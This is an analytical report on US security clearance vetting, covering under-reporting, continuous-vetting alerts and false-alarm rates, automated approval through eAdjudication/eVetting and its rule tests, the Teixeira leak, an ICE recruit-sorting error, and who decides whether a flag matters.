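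Fear can keep people from reporting a problem even when the final decision would be in their favour. Another study that PERSEREC summarises, based on a 2016 survey of active-duty personnel, found that almost half of those who might need mental-health support did not seek it. They tended to worry more about their careers than those who sought support. The survey cannot show that this worry kept them from seeking support, and they may have feared career damage unrelated to a clearance. But if people avoid even a doctor for this reason, they are unlikely to speak openly to a security office.

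### Whether constant checks make self-reports redundant

The evidence on under-reporting supports an argument for relying on software. Record checks run whether or not people are honest, and those with the most to hide have the strongest reason to stay silent. If an alert about Joan's arrest arrives the next day anyway, her duty to report it may seem to add only paperwork and a chance to break a rule by accident. This argument is strong for arrests, warrants and overdue debts, because an agency that depended on self-reports to discover them would miss many.

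Even for these facts, a self-report can add details missing from the record. The directive requires a person who reports an arrest to give the circumstances and any outcome, and a person who reports a financial problem to give the reason, such as Joan's dispute over her hospital bill. A reviewer could ask for this information after receiving the alert, but a prompt report saves time and gives some evidence of honesty.

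The stronger reply is that many relevant facts leave no record. Dickerhoof and colleagues found that most required disclosures were absent from the databases they examined. No operational system could reveal that someone had failed to report blackmail, and none listed foreign roommates or misuse of computer systems. Insider-threat software has since made some computer misuse detectable, but a foreign agent's first friendly conversation with Joan in a hotel bar would still leave no data for a program to match. If she reported the conversation, the agency could warn her before she had done anything wrong.

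The government needs people to report facts that no record contains, but it may not get those reports. People may be even less willing to disclose a secret approach than a drug test that their commander already knows about. On the other hand, some commanders may not have reported a drug test because they assumed the result was already on record, which nobody can assume about a conversation in a bar. Researchers cannot calculate the reporting rate for unrecorded facts because they have no list of such facts to compare with the reports.

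### The Teixeira leak

Jack Teixeira, a young airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, shared classified documents on the chat platform Discord in 2022 and 2023. He pleaded guilty, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera’s Unit following unauthorized disclosure*, the Air Force's inspector general investigated his unit separately from the criminal case, examining its environment and its compliance with security rules.

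The inspector general found that some members of Teixeira's unit and chain of command knew of as many as four occasions on which he had sought out intelligence he did not need for his work. Supervisors had told him to stop. A few people who knew most of the story deliberately kept the full details from security officials because they feared the officials would overreact. The inspector general concluded that if any of them had spoken up, the leaks would probably have ended several months sooner.

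In December 2023 the Air National Guard disciplined 15 service members, from sergeants to colonels, for dereliction of duty (MPR News, *Air National Guard disciplines 15 members in wake of Discord intel leak*, 2023). It removed the commander of the intelligence wing, and the Air Force reassigned the mission of the group where Teixeira worked.

Checks of credit and court records were unlikely to catch this behaviour, because reading intelligence reports creates no debt and no criminal charge. Software that monitored his use of the classified network might have flagged it. But he worked in computer support and had wide access, so the software would have needed some way to distinguish reading out of curiosity from maintenance work. His colleagues knew what his job involved and that supervisors had already warned him, so they had better evidence than an anomaly score could provide. They had personal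 reasons not to act on it.

One disastrous case cannot show how often such warnings are right. Other airmen have presumably read beyond their duties out of harmless interest, and their cases never became public. A supervisor who notices this behaviour cannot know whether it is harmless, which is a reason to report it to someone who can compare it with other information. The response supervisors expect also matters, because a sergeant who believes that any report will end a harmless colleague's career may think it decent to keep quiet.

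Researchers had identified this problem before the leak. A 2019 study summarised by PERSEREC concluded that supervisors would report more if they had a clear, easy system they trusted. Experts interviewed for the study wanted better relations between supervisors and security managers, and training based on realistic scenarios. Some also wanted penalties for people who fail to report. The Guard imposed such penalties after the leak. This may discourage other supervisors from staying silent, but it doesn't reassure them that security officials will respond proportionately.

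## Rare misconduct, false alarms and reviewers' time

A supervisor may not report a colleague for fear that the suspicion is wrong and the colleague will suffer for it. Software that checks millions of people raises the same worry on a larger scale. Serious misconduct is rare, so even an accurate check can mostly flag people who give no cause for action. Reviewers have to find the few correct flags among the false ones, and unless more reviewers are added, they have less time for each flag as the total grows.

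### How rarity lowers precision

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends on three quantities. The base rate (b) is the share of the screened population that gives real cause for action. The detection rate (d) is the share of those people that the software flags. The false-alarm rate (f) is the share of everyone else that it flags.

precision = (b × d) ÷ [(b × d) + (1 − b) × f]

The part before the division sign gives the right flags, and the part after it gives all flags, right and wrong.

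In an illustrative example with invented rates, software screens 4,000,000 people, of whom 4,000 (1 in 1,000) give cause for action. It flags 90 percent of these and 2 percent of the other 3,996,000. That makes 3,600 correct flags and 79,920 false ones, so the precision, or share of flags that are correct, is 3,600 ÷ 83,520, about 4.3 percent. The software also misses 400 people who give cause for action.

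If 1 in 1,000 employees gives cause for action, and a system flags 90 percent of them and 2 percent of everyone else, the chance that a flagged employee has given cause for action is about 1 in 23. Before the check, the odds are 1 to 999. A flag multiplies them by 0.90 ÷ 0.02, or 45, which brings them to about 1 to 22. Despite this large increase, a flagged employee is still very likely to be in the clear, which someone who hears only the 90 and 2 percent figures may not realize.

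If reviewers then wrongly clear 10 percent of the correct flags and wrongly uphold 5 percent of the false ones, they correct almost 76,000 false alarms. But they still uphold 3,996 false flags along with 3,240 correct ones, so more than half of the people they decide against should have been cleared. They also clear 360 people who gave cause for action, which brings the total number of misses to 760.

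The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption changed | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision | Wrong decisions against people | Share of decisions against people that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,600 | 79,920 | 4.3% | 3,996 | 45% |
| Software detects everyone who gives cause | 4,000 | 79,920 | 4.8% | 3,996 | 47% |
| Software flags 0.2% of everyone else, not 2% | 3,600 | 7,992 | 31% | 400 | 89% |
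| 1 person in 100 gives cause | 36,000 | 79,200 | 31% | 3,960 | 89% |
| 1 person in 10,000 gives cause | 360 | 79,992 | 0.4% | 4,000 | 7% |
| Reviewers wrongly uphold 1% of wrong flags | 3,600 | 79,920 | 4.3% | 799 | 80% |
| Reviewers wrongly uphold 10% of wrong flags | 3,600 | 79,920 | 4.3% | 7,992 | 29% |

Perfect detection would barely change the precision, although it would matter a great deal for security. Precision depends far more on the base rate and the false-alarm rate. An agency has little control over how many of its staff misbehave, but it can lower the false-alarm rate by using better data or by raising a cut-off, which also increases misses.

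Better data, such as fingerprints, would settle many doubtful matches. The FBI's Rap Back service tells an agency when the police report something new about a person whose fingerprints are on file. ClearanceJobs' *Security Clearance Process* (2024) reported that more than 602,000 people were enrolled and the service had produced 2,232 alerts so far that year, 1,258 of them for arrests. DCSA is now extending the service to contractors, starting with those whose prints have been on file since May 2018.

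Wrong flags outnumber right ones by about 22 to 1, so the share of wrong flags that reviewers uphold strongly affects the number of wrong decisions. If hurried reviewers upheld 10 percent of wrong flags instead of 5, they would make almost 4,000 more wrong decisions.

### How realistic the example is

Official figures provide a rough check on the base rate. Perry Russell-Hunter directs the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, which gives contractors a legal hearing before they lose a clearance. He said in March 2026 that 98 percent of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favourably, according to the minutes of NISPPAC (2026), the government's advisory committee on contractor security. DCSA (2021) slides on contractor cases suggest a similar rate, listing 4,100 denials and revocations and 149,300 adjudications.

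With a base rate of 2 percent, the precision in the example would rise to about 48 percent. But Russell-Hunter's figure includes applicants as well as staff, and each of those investigations covered years of a person's life. Alerts concern people who have already passed such an investigation, and usually report one recent event. So probably well below 2 percent of approved staff give new cause for action in any one quarter.

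The base rate also depends on what counts as cause for action. Many more flags are right if cause for action includes a conversation about a late loan payment than if it includes only cases that end in revocation. A flag can be a false alarm in this sense even when the data are correct, as with the flag on Joan's unpaid hospital bill, which was real.

The minutes also suggest that the example overstates how often reviewers make mistakes. Before the government can take away a contractor's clearance, it must set out its grounds in a statement of reasons. Over the past calendar year, Russell-Hunter's office reviewed 1,024 of these statements and rejected 90, or about 9 percent, as factually or legally inaccurate. That rate is far lower than the example's, where 55 percent of decisions are wrong. But lawyers who check a statement for accuracy may pass one that describes a debt correctly and gives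 it too much weight.

### Why low precision can be acceptable

The software may still be worth using at a precision of 4.3 percent. An investigator examining staff at random would have to check about 1,000 people to find one who gave cause for action, and the flags reduce that to 23. If checking a flag takes two hours, finding each real case takes about 46 hours, which a government might consider worthwhile if the person was selling secrets.

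Officials also value the speed. According to the Performance Accountability Council, DCSA estimates that continuous vetting reveals problem behaviour three years earlier in high-risk posts, in addition to the gain of about seven years for Secret-level posts. Federal agencies surveyed by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) named real-time information about their staff as the main benefit of the vetting reform.

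These are good reasons to want correct flags, but they don't account for the harm false ones do. In clean-case screening, a false alarm mostly wastes time, because a person has to review a case that would otherwise have been approved automatically. For someone already in post, the harm depends on how long the alert stays open and what the person cannot do in the meantime.

### The rise and fall in alerts

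The number of actual alerts is of the same order of magnitude as the example's 83,520 flags. Czyz reported 30,000 alerts a quarter in fiscal year 2023 and 100,000 from April to June 2025. If staffing had stayed the same, the time available for each alert would have fallen by 70 percent, for example from two hours to 36 minutes. The council's published metrics do not include the number of reviewers, so outsiders cannot tell how much extra staff or better software offset the increase. Agencies still process alerts on older systems while they wait for the delayed National Background Investigation Services.

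The number of new alerts then fell sharply, from about 125,000 between July and September 2025 to about 50,000 in the next quarter and 53,000 in the one after that. Jones estimated these figures in *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, a guide on a job board for cleared staff, by measuring the bars on the council's chart against the axis, because the bars have no figures on them. The council's report for October to December 2025 supports the estimate for that quarter. It gave an average of 1.13 new alerts per quarter for every 100 people enrolled, or about 50,000 for 4.4 million people.

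The council has not explained the fall in alerts. It suggested the government shutdown from 1 October to 12 November 2025 as the reason for a drop in preliminary determinations in the same quarter, and the shutdown is an obvious possible cause of the fall in alerts too. But the council's next metrics showed that preliminary determinations jumped back after the shutdown ended, while alerts hardly recovered.

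Alternatively, the peak may have come from newly enrolled people, whose first check can return several years of old records at once. Enrolment of public trust staff rose from 10 to 27 percent in the peak quarter, but it kept rising as alerts fell, and the chart published at the time was labelled as covering only national security staff. Later editions omit that label, so they may not cover the same people.

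DCSA may also have changed its rules, for instance by raising a cut-off or merging duplicate alerts. Removing 70,000 false alarms a quarter would greatly improve precision and give reviewers more time for the remaining alerts, but removing correct alerts would mean more misses. We can't tell from the totals alone which kind disappeared.

Agencies also differ in what they call an alert. The Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 in one quarter, according to Jamison, several times as many as DCSA's service produced for most of the government. The department probably counts every raw signal, while the council counts only those an analyst has triaged. Even within one system, the total depends on the stage at which alerts are counted. In 2021 DCSA reported 44,000 valid alerts, but only 19,000 (43 percent) contained information it did not already have.

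Official data on vetting also have a poor record for accuracy. GAO (2025) found that more than 60 percent of the clearance data it reviewed were unreliable. Among agencies' figures on how long cases take, 86 percent were inaccurate, and a third were off by more than 20 percent. GAO examined the data agencies send to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, not DCSA's alert counts, but the finding is a reason for caution about any official average waiting time.

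### A growing queue of investigations

Alerts that analysts do not close at triage go to investigators. The Performance Accountability Council reported that the number of alerts waiting for an investigation to resolve them rose from 9,000 to 27,000 between April and June 2026.

This happened at least six months after the peak in new alerts. Some cases from the peak may have taken that long to reach investigators, or analysts may have started to forward a larger share of alerts. Either way, alerts arrived faster than investigators closed them, and the queue grew by about 200 a day.

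The wait for a new case is roughly the length of the queue divided by the rate at which investigators clear it. If they closed 9,000 cases a quarter (an invented figure), a new case would wait about three months in a queue of 9,000 and about nine months in a queue of 27,000. The council does not publish the real rate.

These cases compete for investigators with people who are waiting for a first clearance. DCSA's total inventory rose from a low of 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000, and the council attributed this mainly to alerts. Alerts seem to have played a smaller role, since by the council's own numbers the alert queue grew by 18,000 during the quarter and the total by 54,000 since January. DCSA officials put more weight on demand for initial investigations, according to ClearanceJobs. The council's main report for the same quarter shows a total of only 121,000. That figure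 may leave out alert cases, which would account for most of the gap, but neither document says so.

The council warns that the larger inventory could slow investigations in the coming quarters, and says DCSA is reviewing what to do about it. So far, the average investigation time has continued to fall.

Faster investigations can move the delay to the next stage. In March, a DCSA official told NISPPAC that the agency's work on its old investigations had sent a wave of cases to adjudicators, who now had a backlog of about 12,000. The agency's remedy was to quickly close new cases that raised no issues. This shortens the queue efficiently but doesn't directly help people whose files do contain an issue.

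By September, adjudication was the slowest stage for contractors seeking a first clearance. ClearanceJobs reported that Top Secret cases spent an average of 97 days in investigation and 126 in adjudication, while Secret cases spent 59 and 117. These figures cover applicants, not people with alerts, but DCSA's adjudicators decide both kinds of case, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and Continuous Vetting*.

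A shortage of time can therefore do harm in two ways. Reviewers who must keep up with arrivals spend less time on each alert and probably make more mistakes, even if repeated false alarms have not dulled their attention. If they take the time they need instead, the queue grows and the people in it wait. The tripled inventory is evidence of waiting. Reviewers could be rushed as well, but the inventory does not show that they are being careless.

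### How an open alert can hold someone back

Suppose an alert links Joan Pruett to a fraud charge that is really against another woman of the same name. Joan keeps her clearance and her job. A month later her employer wins a new contract and wants to move her to it. The new programme's security staff see an unresolved issue on her record and wait for DCSA to settle it. The post has to be filled sooner, so her employer gives it to someone else. DCSA then closes the alert in Joan's favour, but she cannot appeal the loss of the post because no official decided anything against her.

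The formal rules do not require officials to delay a person's move while an alert is open, because an alert has no legal force. According to *When Continuous Vetting Flags Your Cleared Employee*, the employer's duty to cut off access begins when the government denies, suspends or revokes the person's eligibility. But someone has to approve the move, and an official who does so despite an open alert takes a personal risk that waiting would avoid.

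LaToya Coleman took this complaint to the advisory committee in September 2026. ClearanceJobs reported that contractors also told the meeting they have no reliable timeline for when DCSA will resolve an open issue, and that some of the people affected continue to work in trusted positions. There is an argument for refusing new secrets to people who are still trusted with the ones they have, even though it may seem inconsistent. The new programme may be more sensitive, and nobody can take back a secret once a person has learned it. But the longer the alert stays open, the weaker this argument becomes as a reason for making an innocent person wait.

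Official statistics can omit moves that an alert has stopped. The council reports that moving a cleared person to another Defense Department organisation now takes up to two days on average. If that average covers only completed moves, it excludes a stopped move until the alert is resolved, and it never includes a move that the employer abandons.

Average review times for alerts can mislead in a similar way. Jamison reports that the Department of Homeland Security takes an average of 13 days to review an alert and rates 92 percent of its alerts as low risk, 6 percent as medium and 2 percent as high. If it closed the low-risk alerts in 5 days and the rest in 105, the average would still be 13 days, but an employee with a medium-risk alert could wait more than three months.

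The total delay can be large even if every final decision is correct. In the illustrative example, 79,920 people are wrongly flagged. If each flag stayed open for 13 days, the delays would add up to more than 2,800 years. Most of these people would never notice, because they would not try to change posts during those days, but a correct decision could come too late for the few who did.

### The agency's answer

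Tom Giancoli, who heads DCSA's personnel security branch, told the September meeting that the agency was collecting more information on how it manages and resolves alerts, and that it has trouble contacting some of the people involved. Continuous vetting produces alerts about people who have changed employers or left trusted work altogether, and an investigator cannot settle a disputed charge without finding the person. The five-year questionnaire updates should help, but a phone number can go out of date long before the next update.

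Contractors proposed that DCSA involve the company's security officer earlier. The officer knows whether the person still works there, usually has a current phone number, and knows whether a new post depends on the answer. This would probably speed up many cases, but it would also tell the employer about an unconfirmed alert, and an employer might quietly pass over someone like Joan because of another person's charge. DCSA could reduce this risk by asking the officer only for contact details until an analyst had confirmed that the record belonged to the right person.

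The National Association of Federal Veterinarians' *Trusted Workforce 2.0 a mixed bag for agencies, contractors so far* reports that 35 percent of respondents to a GAO survey had difficulty getting information after receiving an alert about an employee. Without knowing what the alert is about, an employer cannot judge whether to hold the post open for a week or find somebody else.

### How often an alert changes the outcome

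The council's supplemental metrics for the first three quarters of fiscal year 2026 don't include the number of alerts that led the government to suspend, revoke or restrict someone's eligibility. Individual successes are easier to find. For example, FedManager's *Continuous Vetting For All DOD Security Clearance Holders In New DCSA Program* reports that the person in the attempted-murder warrant case lost their clearance.

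About 948,000 contractors are enrolled. At the council's average of 1.13 new alerts per 100 people per quarter, they would generate roughly 43,000 alerts a year. Russell-Hunter's office reviewed 1,024 statements of reasons in a year. If all of those had begun with an alert, about 2.4 percent of new alerts would have led to a formal case. The true share is probably lower, since some of the statements must have concerned applicants.

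This calculation combines figures from different periods, and contractors may not attract alerts at the average rate. It also omits cases that ended because the person resigned, and alerts that were useful without leading to a formal case, such as those that led an agency to help someone with debts. It is therefore not a reliable measure of precision, but it suggests that formal action follows only a few alerts in every hundred, and that most people waiting for DCSA to resolve an alert will keep their clearance.

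## Automatic approval of cases without flags

Adjudicators have more time for doubtful cases if they don't have to read the easy ones. Since 2010 the Pentagon has let the eAdjudication software approve some people without human review, a practice called clean-case screening. The software cannot refuse a case. If anything in a file falls outside its rules, a human adjudicator decides.

An applicant can lose a job because of a refusal, and the decision may depend on an explanation that no database holds, such as Joan Pruett's dispute with her insurer. Software that only compares entries with a list can't take such an explanation into account, so it makes sense to leave refusals to people. But this protects applicants better than it protects the government, because nobody reads the files that the software approves, and an applicant whose problem the software missed has no reason to complain.

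### How the software decides

Luis Ortega, an invented mechanic, needs a Secret clearance for a job at an air base. Once investigators have finished his case, the software compares two files with a list of permitted values, as Baweja, Morse and colleagues (2020), in *eAdjudication*, explain. One file is his questionnaire and the other is a summary of the investigation. Youpa, Baweja and colleagues (2018), in *Tier 1 and Tier 3 eAdjudication Business Rule Validation*, set out the steps for a Secret-level case:

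1. The software confirms that it can read the file, that the file has a full name and Social Security number, and that it contains only the expected kinds of check. The agency that investigated must also have rated the case "no issues".
2. It compares each answer on the questionnaire with the expected one, such as "no" to the question about illegal drugs.
3. It confirms that investigators made every required check and that each result is on the permitted list.
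4. It searches internal security files for incidents reported since the investigation began.
5. If everything matches, it approves the case. Otherwise it sends the case to an adjudicator.

Suppose Luis wrote that he graduated in June, but his school's records list May. The education check returns a discrepancy, which is not a permitted value, so his case goes to a human adjudicator. Baweja and colleagues give a misremembered graduation month as an example of how small an error can prevent automatic approval. The adjudicator will almost certainly approve Luis, but he has to wait for that decision.

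The list specifies what is acceptable, not what is suspicious, so anything its designers did not foresee goes to a human. This makes many software faults fairly harmless. In the first trial with Secret-level cases, a rule about fingerprints flagged 255 of 256 files. In later trials, the software flagged cases because the data had a blank instead of "pending". Both faults would have made extra work for adjudicators without approving anyone by mistake.

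This strictness made applicants with immigrant families more likely to wait for a human decision. In the 2020 study, 2,421 Secret-level cases failed because the file contained a type of check the software had no rule for. The most common was an immigration check on a foreign-born spouse or relative, and the case failed regardless of what the check found.

The first step also makes the software depend on the investigating agency's rating. If investigators never found a conviction, or rated a troubling file "no issues", the software would be unlikely to detect the problem. DCSA's *e-Adjudication* lists the service as available for low-risk posts and Secret-level cases, so a human would have decided Joan's Top Secret case even if her file had contained no issues.

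### The rule tests of 2020

Baweja and colleagues, working for the Pentagon's research office PERSEREC, looked for rules that the government could safely relax. They took 6,331 Secret-level cases, nearly all from October and November 2018, that humans had already decided. Humans had approved all but one. Under the existing rules, the software approved only 224 cases and flagged the other 6,107. One of those flags was right, a precision of about 0.02 percent.

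A wrong flag here mostly wastes time, because an adjudicator then reads the file, as happened with every file before the software existed. The software did much better in an earlier test by Youpa and colleagues, approving 55 percent of 2,444 Secret-level cases, but that test used only cases rated "no issues". Such cases made up a third of the 2020 sample, and the software approved only about one in nine of them, largely because so many files contained checks without a rule. Neither sample was random, so neither gives a reliable estimate of how much work the software saves.

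The researchers tried eight sets of rule changes, seven of them on the Secret-level cases. They also tested changes on 2,694 low-risk cases. The table compares the original rules with the most successful set for each group.

| | Secret-level cases | Low-risk cases |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 6,331 | 2,694 |
| Approved by software, original rules | 224 (3.5%) | 428 (15.9%) |
| Approved by software, changed rules | 787 (12.4%) | 945 (35.1%) |
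| False alarms, original rules | 6,106 (96.5%) | 2,254 (83.7%) |
| False alarms, changed rules | 5,543 (87.6%) | 1,737 (64.5%) |
| Reduction in percentage points | 8.9 | 19.2 |
| Reduction relative to original false alarms | 9.2% | 22.9% |
| Misses found | 0 | 0 |

The study's summary describes the reductions as 9 and 19 percent, but these are percentage points, or shares of all the cases. The relative reduction is almost the same for Secret-level cases but larger for low-risk cases, at 23 percent.

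The study also gives two different figures for the share of low-risk applicants whom humans approved, 91 percent and 99.6 percent. The second is correct, since humans approved 2,682 of the 2,694. The first seems to come from dividing by the original sample of 2,965, before the researchers excluded 271 cases with unclear outcomes. The difference matters because a 91 percent approval rate would mean about 240 unfavourable decisions against which to test the software, when there were only 12.

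Some changes corrected obvious mistakes. For example, the original rules flagged boys under 18 for not registering for possible military conscription, although they were too young to be required to. Correcting this kept only five Secret-level cases out of human review. Two other changes kept out many more, and both are harder to judge.

One rule was to accept "undeliverable" as the result of an inquiry to a former employer. This helps an applicant whose old firm has closed. But an undelivered inquiry leaves open the possibility that the firm dismissed him for theft, so the rule treats missing information as a clean result.

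The other change was to allow automatic approval of cases that the investigating agency had coded E, which the study defines as "other disqualifying issues". Humans had nevertheless approved nearly all of the people with this code, who made up 45 percent of the Secret-level sample. The researchers also noticed that the software raised similar flags in these cases and in those rated "no issues". This change added 196 approvals at the Secret level, and each case still had to pass every other rule.

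PERSEREC had tested a similar idea in 2019 and reported 8.4 percent fewer false alarms when it admitted cases rated as having minor or non-actionable issues and stopped checking the conscription answer. By 2020, Baweja and colleagues thought adjusting the list further would gain little. They suggested that software should instead examine the size and age of debts, and read the text of files to tell a wrong job title from a more serious problem. This could spare many more people a wait, but software that interprets text would make errors that a fixed list avoids.

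### Too few refusals to count misses

None of the rule changes produced a miss in the tests. This is weak evidence that they were safe, because the samples contained almost nobody whom the software could have wrongly approved.

In the only unfavourable Secret-level case, the government had sent the person a statement of reasons and was waiting for a reply, so this was not yet a final refusal. Software that missed half of all people who deserved refusal would still have had an even chance of flagging this one. Of the 12 unfavourable low-risk cases, only one ended in refusal. Seven people were approved with counselling or a warning, and four were approved after a second office reviewed their cases. Even if we count all 12, software that missed one such case in five would have flagged every one of them about 7 percent of the time.

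The researchers made the problem worse by excluding 246 low-risk cases that the central adjudication office had handed back to the agency that requested the investigation. The office did this when it could not readily approve someone, so these cases were probably more likely than the rest to end in refusal. Excluding them was sensible, since a transfer might only mean that information was missing, but it removed some of the cases most useful for finding misses.

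Baweja and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cannot rule out misses in a population with more refusals. Two years earlier, Youpa and colleagues had proposed checking for misses by running the software on cases that humans had refused, whatever their rating. About 60 refusals, all correctly flagged, would give reasonable confidence that the software misses fewer than one in 20. At the refusal rate in the Secret-level sample, a random sample would need almost 380,000 cases to include 60 refusals, so researchers would have to select refused cases deliberately. PERSEREC's list of selected reports, which runs to September 2024, includes no later test of the rules, but the list is incomplete and omits the 2020 study.

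A second problem is that both studies treated the human decision as the correct answer. If an adjudicator wrongly cleared someone and the software did the same, the researchers counted a success. If the software flagged a serious problem that the adjudicator had missed, they counted a false alarm. The tests therefore measured how well the software agreed with adjudicators.

In one example from the 2018 study, the software approved some low-risk applicants whose cases human adjudicators had sent back to the hiring agency. When the adjudication office reviewed the cases again, it found that the adjudicators had mistaken them for childcare posts, which follow a different procedure. Without that review, the researchers would presumably have counted the cases as misses. This favours the software, but the office found the error only because the two decisions disagreed. It would have had no reason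 to re-examine a case that both the software and the adjudicators had approved.

### From eAdjudication to eVetting

The government now calls the service eVetting and wants every agency to use it. The Performance Accountability Council counted 39 participating agencies in fiscal year 2026, up from 12 in 2018, against a target of 68. Two joined between April and June. The remaining 29 had until October 2026, the deadline for full adoption.

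The Office of Personnel Management, which sets vetting policy for posts outside national security, is pressing agencies that don't use eVetting to adopt it. In the memorandum *Streamlining Vetting Processes in Support of the Merit Hiring Plan*, Knouff (2026) reports that 34 agencies used eVetting for 102,100 approvals in fiscal year 2025. He tells agencies that they must base any decision not to use it on "demonstrable data" and not on internal preferences or unsupported concerns.

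There are good reasons to use automatic approval more widely. Human review rarely changes the outcome at these levels, and the council says that eVetting gets people to work weeks sooner. Youpa and colleagues cite an official estimate that the first version of the software saved the Pentagon nearly $3.2 million, equal to the salaries of over 28 full-time staff. Adjudicators who don't have to read Luis's file also have more time for someone like Joan.

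But an agency worried about misses would struggle to provide the data Knouff demands, because the published tests contain almost no refusals. It would have to run its own test. The memorandum does not call for agencies that do use eVetting to check a sample of the approvals.

DCSA also planned to offer automatic approval in fiscal year 2026 for preliminary determinations, which let people start work before their investigation is complete. The full investigation would still follow and could expose a mistaken early approval. However, the Performance Accountability Council says its ability to audit the figures on these decisions is limited because it has to collect them from each agency separately. DefenseScoop reports that the Pentagon also plans to let some public trust cases pass through both initial vetting and the final decision automatically.

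### The ICE recruit-sorting error

Software can wrongly put people on an easier path, as happened at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). In autumn 2025 the agency was hiring 10,000 officers and used an AI tool to find applicants with police experience. The tool assigned many people without that experience to the training meant for former officers, according to NBC News' *ICE error meant some recruits were sent into field offices* (2026). Former officers needed only four weeks of online training, while others had to take an eight-week course in person, according to Police1.

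The tool apparently treated anyone whose résumé contained the word "officer" as a former police officer, according to the news aggregator Particle News (2026). Such a rule would also count a bank's loan officer as former police. Particle News says that ICE discovered the error that autumn, began reviewing new hires by hand and ordered those affected back to the academy.

The account comes from two officials who spoke anonymously to NBC News, and the other outlets repeat it. The officials did not know how many recruits were affected. They also said field offices give new officers further instruction, so, as The Daily Beast notes, those recruits probably received more training before deployment. The error may therefore have done less harm than the headlines suggest.

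This tool sorted people for training, not for a clearance, and was not part of eVetting. One matching word could apparently put an applicant on the shorter path, whereas eVetting approves people only if every entry matches. A single misread word is therefore much less likely to produce a wrong approval in eVetting.

In both systems, an error in a person's favour gives nobody an immediate reason to recheck the decision. A former police officer wrongly sent on the longer course might have complained, but a loan officer wrongly sent on the shorter one might have assumed that ICE had chosen the right course.

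Such an error could also weaken later checks. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in September that ICE recruits had gone to training before the agency verified their identities and criminal histories, and that those with police experience faced even less scrutiny. The newspaper did not connect this with the AI tool. But if ICE also used the tool's classification to decide how closely to check recruits, some would have received a lighter background check because of experience they did not have.

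### Auditing approved cases

After introducing the first version of eAdjudication, the Pentagon periodically took a random 1 percent of approved cases and had humans decide them again to look for misses. Youpa and colleagues recommended regular audits for the newer rules as well. Neither the council's latest reports nor Knouff's memorandum mentions such audits, so outsiders cannot tell whether agencies still carry them out.

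An audit like this takes little time. A 1 percent sample of the 102,100 automatic approvals in fiscal year 2025 would be 1,021 cases. If reading a case for the audit took as long as deciding it normally, the audit would use about 1 percent of the time saved by automatic approval.

An audit of 1,000 automatic approvals would quickly reveal a serious fault. If a bad update caused 2 percent of approvals to be wrong, the sample would contain about 20 wrong approvals. The audit could miss rarer errors. If one approval in 1,000 was wrong, there would be about 102 wrong approvals a year, and the sample would have a 36 percent chance of containing none. An audit that found no errors would be consistent with as many as 300 wrong approvals a year. To be reasonably sure that fewer than one in 10,000 was wrong, adjudicators would have to read about 30,000 cases, which would give up almost a third of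 the savings.

Agencies could get more from a small audit by including extra files that passed only because of a recent rule change, such as those in which the letter to a former employer came back undelivered. They would still need a random sample to find problems that nobody expected. Random audits would also make the system harder to exploit. Baweja and colleagues published dozens of the permitted values, and someone trying to infiltrate an agency could present a file that matched them. With random audits, the infiltrator could not be sure of avoiding a human reader, although a skilled one might fool the reader too.

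Rereading a file cannot reveal what investigators missed. To learn that, an agency would have to reinvestigate some approved people, which costs far more than rereading their files.

DCSA could use continuous vetting as a cheaper, partial substitute. It could compare how often serious alerts arise among people approved by software and among similar people approved by humans, and look separately at alerts about events before the approval. A higher rate in the software's group would be a reason to tighten the rules. The comparison would still miss anyone whose records never reach a database, but DCSA could use it to assess both the software and the adjudicators against what people had done. The council's published figures on alerts do not separate the two groups.

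## Deciding whether a flag matters

When eVetting can't approve a case, or continuous vetting raises an alert about someone in post, people have to work out what the information means. They face five questions, and no one person answers all of them.

| Question | Who answers it in US vetting | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the right person? | DCSA analyst | Name, birth date, Social Security number |
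| Is the fact true? | Investigator | Court papers, lenders' letters, an interview |
| Is it relevant to the post? | Nobody clearly | A preset threshold, the duties of the post |
| Do other facts outweigh it? | Adjudicator | The whole file, including the person's explanation |
| What should follow? | Adjudicator; the employer's security officer carries out the decision | The answers to the other questions |

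*Everything You Need to Know About Continuous Vetting*, a 2023 post by Jones based on an interview with a senior official in the programme, describes three checks that a DCSA analyst makes on a new alert. The analyst confirms whose record it is, confirms that it meets the threshold for an alert, and checks whether the government has already evaluated the information. Thresholds at that time included a misdemeanour arrest in the past five years, and debts more than 120 days overdue that totalled more than $20,000. Someone with many small overdue debts could therefore also meet the debt threshold.

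If the employee has already reported the matter, the analyst doesn't forward an alert, because someone should be handling it. This avoids duplicate work. But a report in the system shows only that someone entered it, so the analyst may be relying on an adjudicator's decision before any adjudicator has read the report.

Investigators have to establish whether the flagged information is true. *Continuous Evaluation* (2018), issued by the Director of National Intelligence as Security Executive Agent, requires them to make "reasonably exhaustive efforts" to confirm that potentially disqualifying information concerns the right person, which can mean several attempts and new leads. Agencies may not take unfavourable action on unverified information alone. These rules should keep Joan Pruett from losing her clearance over another woman's fraud charge, but they probably won't stop her from missing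 a new post while the alert is open.

It is least clear who is responsible for deciding whether a flag is relevant to the post. The 2018 directive requires the agency that sponsors the employee to judge whether information is relevant enough to pursue, but the thresholds in DCSA's systems determine much of this in advance. Adjudicators then apply one common standard for eligibility. An unpaid debt may be more worrying in an officer who pays informants in cash than in an aircraft mechanic, yet the general factors that adjudicators should consider do not include the duties of the post. A common standard lets agencies accept each other's decisions when someone moves between them, but it gives a foreman who knows what a mechanic could damage or steal no formal part in deciding whether the mechanic's debt matters.

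The employer's security officer can start a case and must carry out its result, but does not decide the outcome. DCSA's *Maintaining Personnel Vetting Clearances* tells these officers to submit incident reports about cleared staff. If the government revokes someone's eligibility, the employer cuts off access, debriefs the person and changes any lock combinations they knew, according to *When Continuous Vetting Flags Your Cleared Employee*.

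### The adjudicative guidelines

Adjudicators use the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), also known as Directive 4. The guidelines cover 13 areas of concern: allegiance, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of information technology.

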